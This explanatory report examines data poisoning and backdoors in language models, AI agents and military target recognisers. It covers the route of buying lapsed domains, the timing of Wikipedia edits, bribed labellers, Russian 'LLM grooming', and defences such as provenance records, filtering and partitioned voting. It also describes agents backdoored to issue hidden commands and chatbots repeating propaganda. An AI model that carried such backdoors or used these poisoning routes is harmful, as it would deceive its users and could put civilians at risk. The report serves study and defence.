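Before 2025, researchers usually assumed that a poisoner had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. This would make large models hard to poison, because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text, as developers normally do. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

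The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. In the length example, the boundary would move by about five thousandths of a millimetre if false trucks made up 0.00016% of all trucks.

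The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. The team taught Meta's 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the attack worked.

Gibberish is simple to teach, but a military would care more about a model that quietly left one unit out of its summaries. Souly and colleagues say that complex behaviour may need more examples. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the original training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A different backdoor, which made a model switch languages, slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text.

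### Why more clean data help in one case and not the other

The 1,000 real trucks protect the length rule because their lengths are averaged with those of the false trucks, so each real truck pulls the average back towards 8 metres. Clean data can't offset a backdoor in this way if they never contain the trigger.

Suppose the recogniser can also detect a certain mark on a vehicle's roof. No genuine vehicle has the mark, but an attacker adds 250 pictures of marked launchers labelled "truck" to the archive. Every marked vehicle in the archive is then labelled "truck", whether the archive has 1,000 clean pictures or a million.

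If one genuine launcher in 1,000 happened to have a similar mark, an archive with a million genuine launchers would include 1,000 marked ones with the correct label, and only 20% of marked launchers would be labelled "trucks". Plentiful data therefore protect against a trigger that occurs naturally, so an attacker would want one that doesn't.

The model must also be able to learn an exception. A rule with a single boundary can't, but a large neural network can. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed the difference in a model small enough to solve exactly. Let $\pi$ be the share of one class that the attacker poisons and $\alpha$ the strength of the trigger, meaning how far it changes the input. In a linear model, training gives the trigger a weight roughly proportional to $\pi\alpha$. An input with the trigger then carries a signal of size $\alpha$,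 so the total effect depends on

$$\pi\alpha^2$$

In a model that learns its own features, the effect depends instead on $\pi\alpha^4$, where $\pi$ is the poisoned share of the data and $\alpha$ is the trigger's strength. If the poisoned share falls by a factor of 100, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model but only about 3.2 times as strong against the feature-learning model. Clean accuracy changes with the square of the poisoned share, so cutting the share tenfold reduces the visible damage roughly a hundredfold. Experiments on small public image collections also showed that weaker triggers are enough to attack networks that learn features.

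This theory explains only part of the result with 250 documents. It predicts that diluting the poisoned data with clean data makes the attack harder, whereas Souly and colleagues found that dilution made almost no difference. It also isn't obvious what the "strength" of a phrase in a text would be.

### Follow-up work in 2026

*SilentCall* (2026) tested a more complicated backdoor in an AI agent that operates other software. The backdoor made the agent issue a hidden command. In 161 training runs, it never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, but it often did with about 1,000 or more. This supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. However, the number of clean examples varied only fourfold, a much narrower range than in the 2025 study. The number of poisoned examples needed was also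 several times higher than 250, so there seems to be no universal threshold.

The clean data in these runs helped the attacker in one respect, by keeping the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, the agent did not show the backdoor behavior on prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the behavior also appeared without the trigger.

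*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found a stronger effect of the same kind, using a backdoor that made a model answer in German when the user's name was Michael. With the number of poisoned examples held fixed, adding clean ones raised the share of German answers from 0% to 98.7% in one model. In another, training without clean examples produced at most 4% German answers, even with twenty times as many poisoned ones. When the total was fixed at 30,000 examples, the success rate peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the data poisoned and fell to zero when all of it was poisoned. The model probably has to see other users treated normally before it can learn to treat Michael differently. The share of poisoned data therefore matters here, but lowering it can strengthen the backdoor. Engineers who test suspicious examples by training a model on them alone might wrongly conclude that they are harmless.

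*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed models poisoned in their original training through three later stages of training. After those stages, none of the models produced the planted command in an ordinary test of writing computer commands. On prompts that resembled the poisoned ones but lacked the trigger, they produced it in at most 0.06% of samples. Testers are therefore unlikely to find such a backdoor by accident. However, the attack used a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which for the largest model in the 2025 study would be about 155,000 documents, far more than 250.

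These studies apply most directly to decision-support systems built on language models. Recognisers learn from images and usually have far smaller training sets, so they need separate tests.

### Tests on military vehicles and radar images

The test closest to how a weapon's camera would be used comes from TNO, the Dutch organisation that also generated pictures of military vehicles with diffusion models. Liezenga and colleagues collected 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They digitally added a small coloured patch to 20–40% of the training images and changed the labels to "military truck". They trained two common detectors and tested them on images with and without the patch.

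The attack worked badly, with a success rate of at most 10% when 20% of the images were poisoned. When 40% were poisoned, the rate reached 52%, but the detectors made so many mistakes on clean images that somebody would almost certainly have noticed. In many cases they mistook unpatched vehicles for trucks at least as often as patched ones. Much of the apparent success was therefore ordinary damage from wrong labels, as in the length example, and the detectors may have learned little about the patch.

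The share was large, but the number of poisoned images was not. Even 40% of the whole collection would be only about 580 images. A small archive limits the attacker too, because a few hundred false examples are a conspicuous part of it. (The number of images isn't directly comparable with the number of documents or commands in the language-model studies.)

*CIS-BA* (2025) poisoned the training data of YOLOv3, one of the same detectors. Its trigger was an everyday scene, a person holding an umbrella overhead, rather than a patch. The success rate stopped rising once about 0.9% of the training images were poisoned, and performance on clean images stayed stable. The objects weren't military, but the result shows that poisoning a detector doesn't always require rates as high as TNO's.

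*Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests backdoors on MSTAR radar images of vehicles. It uses federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together without sharing their images. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends its parameter changes to a central server, which averages them. This might suit allies who want a common recogniser but won't hand over their radar recordings.

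With one malicious participant out of ten, the backdoor succeeded 85% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from about 95% to 93%. With three, it succeeded 99% of the time, but clean accuracy fell to 84%. (The paper is mainly about a defence, and these are the results without it.)

Across the experiments, malicious participants altered between 10% and 50% of their own images. The training set had 2,814 images, so if every participant had held an equal number, a single attacker would have altered between 28 and 141. That is worryingly few, but the attacker controlled its own training and could send poisoned updates repeatedly, so it had more influence than someone who only added altered images to an archive.

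| Experiment | Data poisoned | Success rate | Performance on clean images | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liezenga and colleagues, military vehicles | 20% of images | 5–10% | 88–92, down from 95 | Digital patch |
| Same | 30% of images | 17–39% | 77–86, down from 94–95 | Digital patch |
| Same | 40% of images | 35–52% | 62–77, down from 94–95 | Digital patch |
| *CIS-BA*, everyday scenes | About 0.9% of images | Levels off | Stable | Real scene on video |
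| Hou and colleagues, radar | Some images of 1 participant in 10 | 85% | 93%, down from about 95% | Digital mark |
| Same | Some images of 3 participants in 10 | 99% | 84%, down from about 95% | Digital mark |

The clean scores for the military vehicles are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and drop when the system misses objects or raises false alarms. The radar scores are plain accuracy.

Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *CMo-IABA*, used an automated search to design triggers for radar recognisers, in the form of pixel changes that are effective and hard to see. They report that these triggers beat five existing backdoor attacks across six types of model, on MSTAR and a set of ship images. They write that nobody had studied backdoors in radar image classifiers before, although Hou and colleagues' tests had appeared in January, six months earlier.

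Backdoor attacks using overhead photographs date back to at least 2022. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes what it calls the first tests of backdoors in satellite image classifiers, which used a white patch as the trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022) replaced visible patches with changes people can't see. They tested the attack on programs that label a whole scene and on programs that label each part of it.

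*OOBA* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor in detectors for overhead images that can either change an object's class or shift the box drawn around it. A shifted box could matter for a weapon even if the label is right. If a munition aims at the centre of a 12-metre box around a launcher, and the box has moved 10 metres to one side, the munition will hit the ground next to the launcher.

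### From an image file to a real vehicle

Apart from the umbrella, the triggers in these experiments were digital changes to images. To use a backdoor against a weapon without breaking into its computer, an enemy would need a physical trigger that the weapon's sensor records clearly. *SAIPAS* (2025) reports that nobody had physically demonstrated an attack on radar target recognition, and that the attacks researchers call "physical" took place in simulation. Unlike a mark in an image file, which can have any shape and brightness, a mark on a real vehicle has to reflect radio waves, and its appearance changes with the angle of the radar.

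RAND's printed patches failed on the Jeep, which is a reason for caution about all digital results. A backdoor trigger may work better, though, because a poisoner can train the model to respond to it, while an attacker using an adversarial patch has to exploit whatever the model has already learned. The poisoner could include examples of the trigger at several sizes and angles, but that would require more poisoned images, and the enemy would have to get them into the training data before the model was built.

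## How poisoned data could reach a military system

An attacker with a trigger that works on a real vehicle must still get poisoned examples into somebody else's training data. This is easier when the military is short of data, because it has to accept material from people it doesn't control.

### How a shortage creates openings

An army with too few pictures of launchers taken and labelled by its own people has to rely on outside sources. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, describes the usual shortcuts. Developers download datasets without checking where they came from, pay non-experts to label images, or adapt a model that somebody else trained. Each shortcut gives outsiders some influence over the resulting system. Military developers take these shortcuts too; the Pentagon, for example, has used gig workers to label data for its drones.

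A shortage also makes it harder to reject doubtful data. An army with a million pictures can discard a suspicious tenth of them and lose little, but an army with forty may lose its only picture of a launcher in snow if it discards four. Breaking Defense's *Big Bad Data* points out that many datasets are widely shared because good data are hard to get. One poisoned dataset can therefore affect several systems.

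### Six ways in

| Route | What the attacker needs | Does it take a cyber attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Public web data | A website, or an account on a site that anyone can edit | No |
| Downloaded pretrained models | Somewhere to publish a model, or influence over the data its makers use | No |
| Labelling contractors | A job with the contractor, or a worker who will take a bribe | No |
| Allied data exchanges | A way into one partner's data | Not on the final victim |
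| Stored data | The ability to change files | Yes, unless an insider helps |
| Scenes staged for sensors | Something to film, in a place where the enemy will film it | No |

Only one of these routes normally requires breaking into the military's own computers. Hershkovitz similarly writes that an attacker may only need to leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it. Keeping a network off the internet blocks an intruder but not the other routes, because the military itself brings the poisoned data in.

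Pretrained models are attractive to an army with few pictures of its own, but that shortage also makes it hard for the army to check or correct them. Kwik notes that attackers have sometimes replaced an entire finished model with a tampered one. If several weapons share a base model, a backdoor in it may be present in all of them.

A labeller can usually change labels but not pictures. Suppose 50 people split the 10,000 images that one Maven algorithm might need, so that each labels 200. One corrupt worker could then mislabel 2% of the total. Having three people label every image and taking the majority answer would outvote that worker, but at a minute per image the work would grow from about 167 hours to 500. A military that can barely pay for one set of labels may not pay for two more.

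Allies can pass on poisoned data without knowing it. Companies that train models on Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform can't view the frames, so they would depend on Ukraine to find any poisoned ones. Federated learning has a similar weakness because no partner sees the others' images.

Someone who can alter stored data has the most control, because they can change pictures and labels together. This kind of access is also the hardest for an outsider to get.

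### Web pictures for $60

Many public image collections contain only web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the pictures from those addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that some of the addresses used domain names whose registration had lapsed. Anyone could buy those domain names and supply different pictures to people who later downloaded the collection. For $60, the team could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images.

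To test whether that was enough to do damage, the team replaced 1,000 pictures in a private copy, left the captions unchanged and trained a model on it. The model gave a target picture the attacker's chosen wrong label 60% of the time. Over six months, the team counted more than 800 downloads of such collections that a real attacker could have poisoned.

The second method used Wikipedia. Editors remove most vandalism quickly, but developers usually train on official copies of the site, which Wikipedia makes on a predictable schedule. A false edit made shortly before a page is copied could stay in that copy even after editors corrected the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, though they expected edit limits and account blocks to prevent an attack on that scale.

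The researchers did not poison any data themselves. The websites they bought returned an error message, and they edited no articles. They also checked two of the collections for signs that somebody had already used the first method, and found none.

Six of the datasets now come with a digital fingerprint of each image, so a downloader can reject any picture that has changed. But the check can discard much of a dataset. In one collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Many of the mismatches probably came from harmless changes, such as resizing. A developer who needs every picture will be tempted to skip the check.

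Developers use these collections to train general vision models. Poisoned data would affect a weapon only if engineers built its recogniser on such a model and what the model had wrongly learned survived the engineers' own training, which Carlini and colleagues didn't test.

### The Pravda network

The Russia-linked Pravda network is the best-known attempt to put false text where it may be collected to train language models. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), by DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, describes hundreds of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material, mostly by machine translation, and reports links to them in Wikipedia articles. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), whose developers remove its sites from their training data. It appears to be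 aimed more at language models than at human readers. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, named this "LLM grooming", but its researchers' article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, describes the intent only as possible.

Text from the Pravda network has reached at least one major source of training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. The archive held 37 pages from the network's English site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, still a tiny share of the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly release.

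DFRLab concludes that the propaganda has already compromised training data, but developers filter the archive before they use it. In DFRLab's tests, Meta's Llama 3.1 could complete an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. It couldn't reproduce anything from another Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. Llama's training data end in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles appeared, so DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had absorbed those.

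Most other measurements involve chatbots that search the web while answering. A false page found this way is closer to spoofing than to poisoning, because the model's parameters don't change and the error can disappear once the page is taken down.

Even for these chatbots, estimates vary widely. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues collected 416 answers from four chatbots for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They found that 5% supported false claims and 8% cited the network. They criticise NewsGuard for keeping its full list of questions private and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation as if they had repeated it. In their own test, almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions that reliable sources hadn't covered. They attribute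 the citations to these gaps, which they call data voids, rather than to grooming.

The two explanations are compatible. A propagandist who can't outweigh the world's newspapers on a famous subject may be the only source on an obscure one. A backdoor with a rare trigger has the same advantage. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested models on subjects that almost nobody but Kremlin-aligned sites had covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. Many of those answers included a warning or named the source, but Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of them and Mistral in 48%. In one answer, Mistral falsely stated that Russia had captured a Ukrainian village called Volnoye.

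In a July 2026 study, the British think tank Demos asked chatbots about lurid stories from a different Russian outlet and found less repetition. According to *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026), 16.6% of answers treated the material in a way that could help the propagandists, and 52% rejected or debunked it. At least one of the models was already out of service.

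*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), the newest and largest study, suggests that the Pravda network matters little on well-covered subjects. The study, done for a NATO-accredited research centre, analysed 18,263 answers from AI assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 4.0% of those in Latvian. But only 1% of these citations were to the Pravda network, and most of the rest were to overt Russian state media and institutions. Citations of hostile sources didn't become more common before the vote, so the study mainly attributes them to how AI assistants choose sources.

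The figures therefore range from 5% to 70% largely because the researchers asked different questions. This is a problem for military users, whose questions are often obscure. An officer may want to know who holds a particular village this morning, and the enemy may have published the only page about it.

### When a decoy becomes poison

An enemy can also poison training data with plywood decoys. Suppose a drone films the 100 decoys and 20 launchers from the earlier example, and the recogniser flags 90 of the decoys and 18 of the launchers. An overworked analyst confirms all 18 flagged launchers, but also mistakes 60 of the flagged decoys for real ones. The next training set then gains 78 pictures labelled "launcher", of which 60 show decoys. If the archive already had 200 pictures of real launchers, decoys now make up 22% of the pictures with that label.

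The decoys are only spoofs when the drone films them. Once engineers retrain the model on that footage, the mistake is in the model's parameters and remains there even after the enemy destroys the decoys. The enemy needs no access to a computer, but it can't rely on this method because it doesn't control what the analyst decides or whether anyone retrains the model.

According to Breaking Defense, Deborah Frincke, then research director at the US National Security Agency, told an AI conference that the agency let analysts give each of a system's findings a thumbs up or thumbs down, and that the system would improve over time. But analysts who can't tell a decoy from a launcher would add wrong labels to the data the system learns from. Schuyler Moore of US Central Command wanted to let soldiers retrain models themselves, which would speed up the response to a new disguise but leave less time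 to catch a bad label.

Correctly labeled data can also be dangerous. Suppose every decoy in the training data has crooked wheels, and analysts correctly label them all "decoy". The model learns to classify anything with crooked wheels as a decoy. If the enemy then hangs crooked plywood wheels on its real launchers, the model may classify those as decoys too. Checking the labels would not reveal the problem, because they are all correct.

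### The case against commercial models

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that militaries may need to keep their AI separate from commercial foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Makers of military and safety-critical systems normally have to document every part and its origin. Nobody can do this for a commercial model trained on a large share of the web, where an enemy may have altered some of the pages. It is equally hard to trace the ratings people gave the model's answers during training, any of which could have been dishonest. Even if a military trains the model further on its own data, it can't vouch for what the model learned before.

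The point about tracing seems right, and testing is a poor substitute because it can easily miss a backdoor.

Training separate models only on military data is harder to justify, because that data is scarce, which is also why commercial models are attractive. A vision model trained only on military pictures would miss what other models learn from billions of ordinary ones. A language model needs so much text that its military builders would probably still use the web, including the same altered pages, though they could at least choose which sites to exclude, as the TildeOpen developers did. Khlaaf and colleagues accept that military-only models would still make mistakes and could still leak their training data, and they recommend finding out whether such models are feasible. The Pentagon instead made agreements in 2026 to put commercial models on classified networks.

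### No confirmed case in a weapon

Nobody has publicly confirmed that an enemy poisoned the training data of a fielded weapon. None of Hershkovitz's four leading cases of poisoning involves a weapon. They are Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that internet users taught to post racist abuse in 2016; Carlini and colleagues' work on Wikipedia and LAION, a demonstration that changed no public data; the Pravda network; and a study of software that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

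The Breaking Defense opinion article *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing* says it is unclear whether the Pentagon has already encountered the problem in its own systems. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that none exists, because a victim might not know it had been attacked, and if it did know, both victim and attacker would have reasons to stay quiet.

### A proposal to poison first

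In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, June 2025), Major Aaron Conti, an American army lawyer, proposed that the United States covertly poison the data of adversaries such as China and Russia. The article appeared on the website of West Point's Lieber Institute and gives his personal views. The aim would be to make enemy drones misidentify American vehicles, or at least to make enemy commanders distrust their software. Intelligence agencies would do the work in peacetime as covert action, which requires a formal decision by the president and notice to Congress. Conti thinks recruiting an insider would be the method most likely to succeed, but also the riskiest.

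Conti acknowledges several problems. Adversaries check their data and might retaliate, and the United States is particularly exposed because it relies on open, commercial and foreign datasets. If a poisoned system killed civilians, its owner could blame Washington. Conti also concedes that poisoning would make misidentification more likely but not certain.

The attacker may also have to act years before a war, without knowing which data the enemy will use or how often it will retrain, and can't easily check whether the poison worked. Chinese researchers who live in the United States are badly placed to tamper with data in a Chinese weapons laboratory, yet Conti supports the idea of recruiting insiders by noting that more than 90% of Chinese doctoral students in AI who come to the United States stay there.

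In *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (Articles of War, 2026), the legal scholar Samuel White points out that civilian and military systems reuse the same datasets, so poisoned data could also damage humanitarian systems that nobody meant to harm, and the damage may be impossible to undo. An attacker that poisons public data might also end up training its own models on it.

The law on poisoning data is unsettled, especially before a war. In Articles of War's *Attacking Big Data*, the lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Jensen conclude that poisoning China's AI data would probably not count as a use of force, but could still be an illegal intervention if it coerced China in matters that international law leaves to each state. They say they aren't advocating it. White sees a deeper gap, since the law of war mostly applies only once fighting starts, and by then the data has already been poisoned.

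Once a war has begun, armies may deceive each other, including by altering data in enemy computers. But they must not cause the enemy to attack civilians by mistake, according to the University of Birmingham's *Mistakes, Machines and Misinformation*. Whether an army may poison data therefore depends partly on which mistakes the data would cause. In the earlier example, false trucks raised the length boundary and hid some launchers. If false launchers instead lowered it from 10 metres to 8.5, the system would mistake 31% of ordinary trucks for launchers, up from 2%, and many of those trucks would have civilian drivers.

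It is also unclear who would be responsible for their deaths. Corn (2026) explains in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* that someone who takes control of an enemy weapon is responsible for what it does, but that corrupting the enemy's decisions is much harder to count as control. Blaming the deceiver could also excuse the side that fired from checking its targets. Kwik would instead ask whether the deceiver could have foreseen the harm.

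### Stealing data without changing them

An attacker who copies a training set without altering it can still do a lot of damage. Brian Sadler, a scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, told Breaking Defense, "If I know your data, I can create ways to fake out your system."

The simplest way to use a stolen dataset is to look for what it lacks. The recogniser in an earlier example missed only 3.9% of launchers in its own tests, because few of them were under nets. An enemy who read the archive would see how few nets it contained and could put every launcher under one. The miss rate would rise to 40%, even though the enemy had not changed any file or parameter.

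The thief can also train a similar model and test decoys or camouflage on it before using them in the field. In RAND's experiment with small, publicly available images, having the training data helped an attacker only slightly, but those images were unusually easy to imitate. Radar images of military vehicles are much harder to replace, so stealing them would probably help more.

A stolen signal library would be especially useful to the army whose signals are in it. If that army's radar has ten modes and the library lists eight, the army learns which two are still secret and can save them for wartime.

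Khlaaf and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes recover training data from a model's answers without copying the files, so letting many people query a model may expose part of the archive it was trained on. Checking the archive for altered images wouldn't detect this theft, because it doesn't change the images.

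## Defences and testing when clean data are few

Most defences against spoofing and poisoning leave less data to train each model, because they discard doubtful pictures, hold good ones back from training, or divide the archive among several models. An army with a million pictures of launchers can use all of these defences, but an army with 200 has to choose which risks to defend against.

### Records of where the data came from

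Provenance is the record of where data came from and who has handled it. For a drone picture, the record might list the aircraft, the sensor, the time and the analyst who labelled it. It can also include a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

Good records expose tampering with stored files, as long as the intruder can't rewrite the records too. They also reduce the work of fixing a problem once somebody discovers it. If the army learns that one of 50 labellers took bribes, it can find that person's 200 labels and redo them in about three hours. Without records, it would have to recheck all 10,000.

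Records of an image's source and handling don't help if the scene itself was faked. A picture of a plywood launcher can have a perfect record because a friendly drone took it, a known analyst labelled it and nobody altered the file.

If 150 of an army's 200 launcher pictures come from websites and nobody knows who took them, a strict rule that every picture must have a record of its origin leaves 50. Since 8 September 2026, the Pentagon has required similar records from teams that write software with AI, who must list the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule covers programmers' AI tools, not target recognisers. A similar rule for recognisers would be easy to follow for new recordings but hard to apply to old ones.

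### Filtering out odd examples

A filter discards training examples that look unlike the rest. For the recogniser that sorts vehicles by length, suppose real trucks average 8 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and an attacker adds ten false trucks, each 14 metres long. A simple filter removes anything more than three standard deviations from the average.

With 1,000 real trucks in the archive, the false ones barely move the average and raise the standard deviation to about 1.16 metres. The filter removes them because they are five standard deviations from the average. With only ten real trucks, the average rises to 11 metres and the standard deviation to about 3.1 metres. The real and false trucks are then all one standard deviation from the average, so the filter keeps them all. Filters that use the median are more resistant to false data, but when half the trucks are false, no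 filter can identify the real ones from their lengths alone.

An attacker can still poison the data with examples that a working filter accepts. If the filter rejects trucks longer than 11 metres, the attacker can plant trucks just under that length. Each one moves the boundary about half as far as a 14-metre truck would, so the attacker needs roughly twice as many.

Filters also remove rare but genuine examples. Suppose ten of the army's 200 launcher pictures show launchers under nets, and an attacker adds ten pictures of trucks labelled "launcher". Both groups may look equally unlike an ordinary launcher, so a filter that discards the 20 oddest pictures could remove every genuine picture of a launcher under a net along with the poison. Those ten genuine pictures would be the most valuable in the archive if the enemy hid its launchers under nets when war started.

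An analyst can check the pictures that the filter flags. Checking 20 pictures takes 20 minutes, so this is easier with a small archive. But the analyst will keep a picture of a netted launcher in the training set only by recognising the launcher, and a good net makes that difficult. The analyst also will not catch a good clean-label attack.

### Combining sensors

A printed patch that hides a launcher from a camera does not hide it from radar or from a receiver that picks up radio signals. Zhang and colleagues at RAND therefore recommend combining sensors, since an enemy would have to fool all of them at once. For a single camera, they suggest using a program to enlarge and shrink each picture and compare the recogniser's outputs, because a patch works only at certain sizes.

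How much this helps depends on the rule for raising an alarm. Suppose each of three sensors misses 20% of launchers and mistakes 5% of trucks for launchers, and their errors are independent. The last column shows what happens if the enemy hides its launchers completely from one sensor.

| Rule for an alarm | Launchers missed | Trucks mistaken for launchers | Launchers missed if one sensor is fooled |
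|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | 0.8% | 14.3% | 4% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 0.7% | 36% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.01% | 100% |

Accepting a detection from any one of the three sensors works best against hiding but worst against decoys, because a decoy then has to fool only one sensor. Requiring all three to agree has the opposite effect. If an army expects both, no single rule is best against both.

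Sensor errors often aren't independent, even when no enemy is causing them. Zhang and colleagues describe the 2018 accident in which an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car had a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, and two of the three failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote among them would also have failed. In the last 5.6 seconds the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it deleted the record of her earlier positions, which it needed to predict her path. Zhang and colleagues recommend that military systems instead keep a running record of each object and add new detections to it, whatever their label.

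A simple vote among sensors needs a separate recogniser for each, trained on labelled examples from that sensor. Learning when to trust one sensor over another also requires examples in which all the sensors recorded the same vehicle at the same moment. An army's 200 launcher photographs probably don't come with matching radar images, and a small munition may have room for only one camera.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

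A recogniser can also be built to label inputs "unknown", as in the radio-signal experiment at Johns Hopkins. This helps with objects that were missing from the training data, such as the mobile crane that a classifier labelled a launcher. Rejecting low-confidence answers isn't enough, because a recogniser like the Air Force's may give wrong answers with high confidence.

Engineers need clean examples, kept out of training, to decide how unusual an input must be before the system rejects it. To reject only 1% of real launchers, they have to find the score that 1% of launchers fall below. With 1,000 held-out pictures of launchers, ten fall below that score, but with only 40, the lowest-scoring picture alone is 2.5% of the total, so the engineers have to guess where the 1% cutoff lies.

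In RAND's experiment with disguised voices, recordings with added static, lower volume or a lower sampling rate were easy to reject because they formed clearly separate groups when the team plotted their statistical properties. The computed attack, which adds static that people can't hear, was much harder to separate from normal speech. An army using this method would also need a large collection of normal recordings for comparison. A good decoy is difficult to reject because its makers designed it to look familiar.

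If a weapon holds its fire whenever an object looks unfamiliar, the enemy can protect its launchers by making them look strange. Holding fire prevents an attack on the wrong object, which matters a great deal to civilians, but it also lets the launchers survive. A human could decide instead if the weapon has a working radio link and there is enough time.

### Fifty models and a vote

The defences described so far try to identify bad data, but another method limits the harm bad data can do even if nobody finds them. Engineers split the training data into 50 parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' outputs by voting.

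Suppose 35 models say "launcher" and 15 say "truck". One poisoned part can affect only the model trained on it, so it can change at most one vote. Each vote that switches from "launcher" to "truck" reduces the lead of 20 by two. After nine switches the result is 26 to 24, and "launcher" still wins. Ten switches would produce a tie. In general, if the leading answer has $a$ votes and the runner-up has $b$, the number of poisoned parts that can't change the result is

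$$\left\lfloor\frac{a-b-1}{2}\right\rfloor=\left\lfloor\frac{35-15-1}{2}\right\rfloor=9$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. This is a proof, so it holds whether the attacker used wrong labels, invisible alterations or a backdoor. It requires a fixed rule for assigning pictures to parts, so that adding one picture doesn't move others around. The proof shows only that poison in nine parts can't change the answer. If 35 models mistake a decoy for a launcher, their wrong answer is just as stable.

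As few as nine poisoned pictures can poison nine parts, if each falls into a different part. If engineers assigned pictures at random, a corrupt labeller with 200 wrong labels would probably reach 49 of the 50 parts. Engineers can instead give each labeller, or each allied country, its own part, so that one dishonest source controls only one vote, however many pictures it supplies.

Splitting 200 launcher pictures among 50 models leaves only four for each. The ten pictures of netted launchers can reach at most ten models, so at least 40 train without any. Those 40 could easily outvote the models that learned something about nets. Voting, like filtering, can therefore suppress rare real examples along with planted ones.

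Using fewer parts leaves each model with more data but gives less protection:

| Parts | Launcher pictures per model | Poisoned parts that can't change a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 24 |
| 10 | 20 | 4 |
| 5 | 40 | 2 |

RAND tested a related defence, which Zhang and colleagues call shelved models. The defender divides its training data, trains a model on each piece and uses one model at a time. If the enemy steals that model's parameters, the defender switches to another. The tests used the same small public pictures as RAND's other experiments and an attacker with no inside knowledge. Under attack, a model trained on all the data was right 18% of the time, while models trained on a third of the data were right 10–12% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

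RAND attacked the models one at a time, so it didn't test voting, and it used spoofing rather than poisoning. But its results show that dividing the data can make each model easier to fool. Zhang and colleagues think shelving may be worthwhile only when the enemy is very likely to know a model's parameters. Another of their defences, scrambling the pixels before passing them to the model, made attacks much less effective but reduced accuracy by 20%.

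A model that starts from a pretrained one would learn more from four pictures. However, if all 50 models start from the same downloaded model, a backdoor in it could affect every vote, and the proof no longer covers the whole system.

### DARPA's two programmes

Defences often work only against the attack they were designed to stop. DARPA (2019) gave this as its reason for starting Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme to develop defences against broad categories of attack.

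GARD produced several tools that anyone can use. DARPA's *GARD* lists Armory, a virtual testbed that runs defences against known attacks in set scenarios; a toolbox for attacking and defending models; APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical adversarial patches; and a set of "test dummies", simple examples of common defences. The toolbox also covers poisoning and model theft, according to DARPA (2021). DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that in March 2024 the agency handed defensive technology from the programme to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office. These tools make it easier to compare defences and find the ones that don't work, but they aren't the general defence that GARD set out to find.

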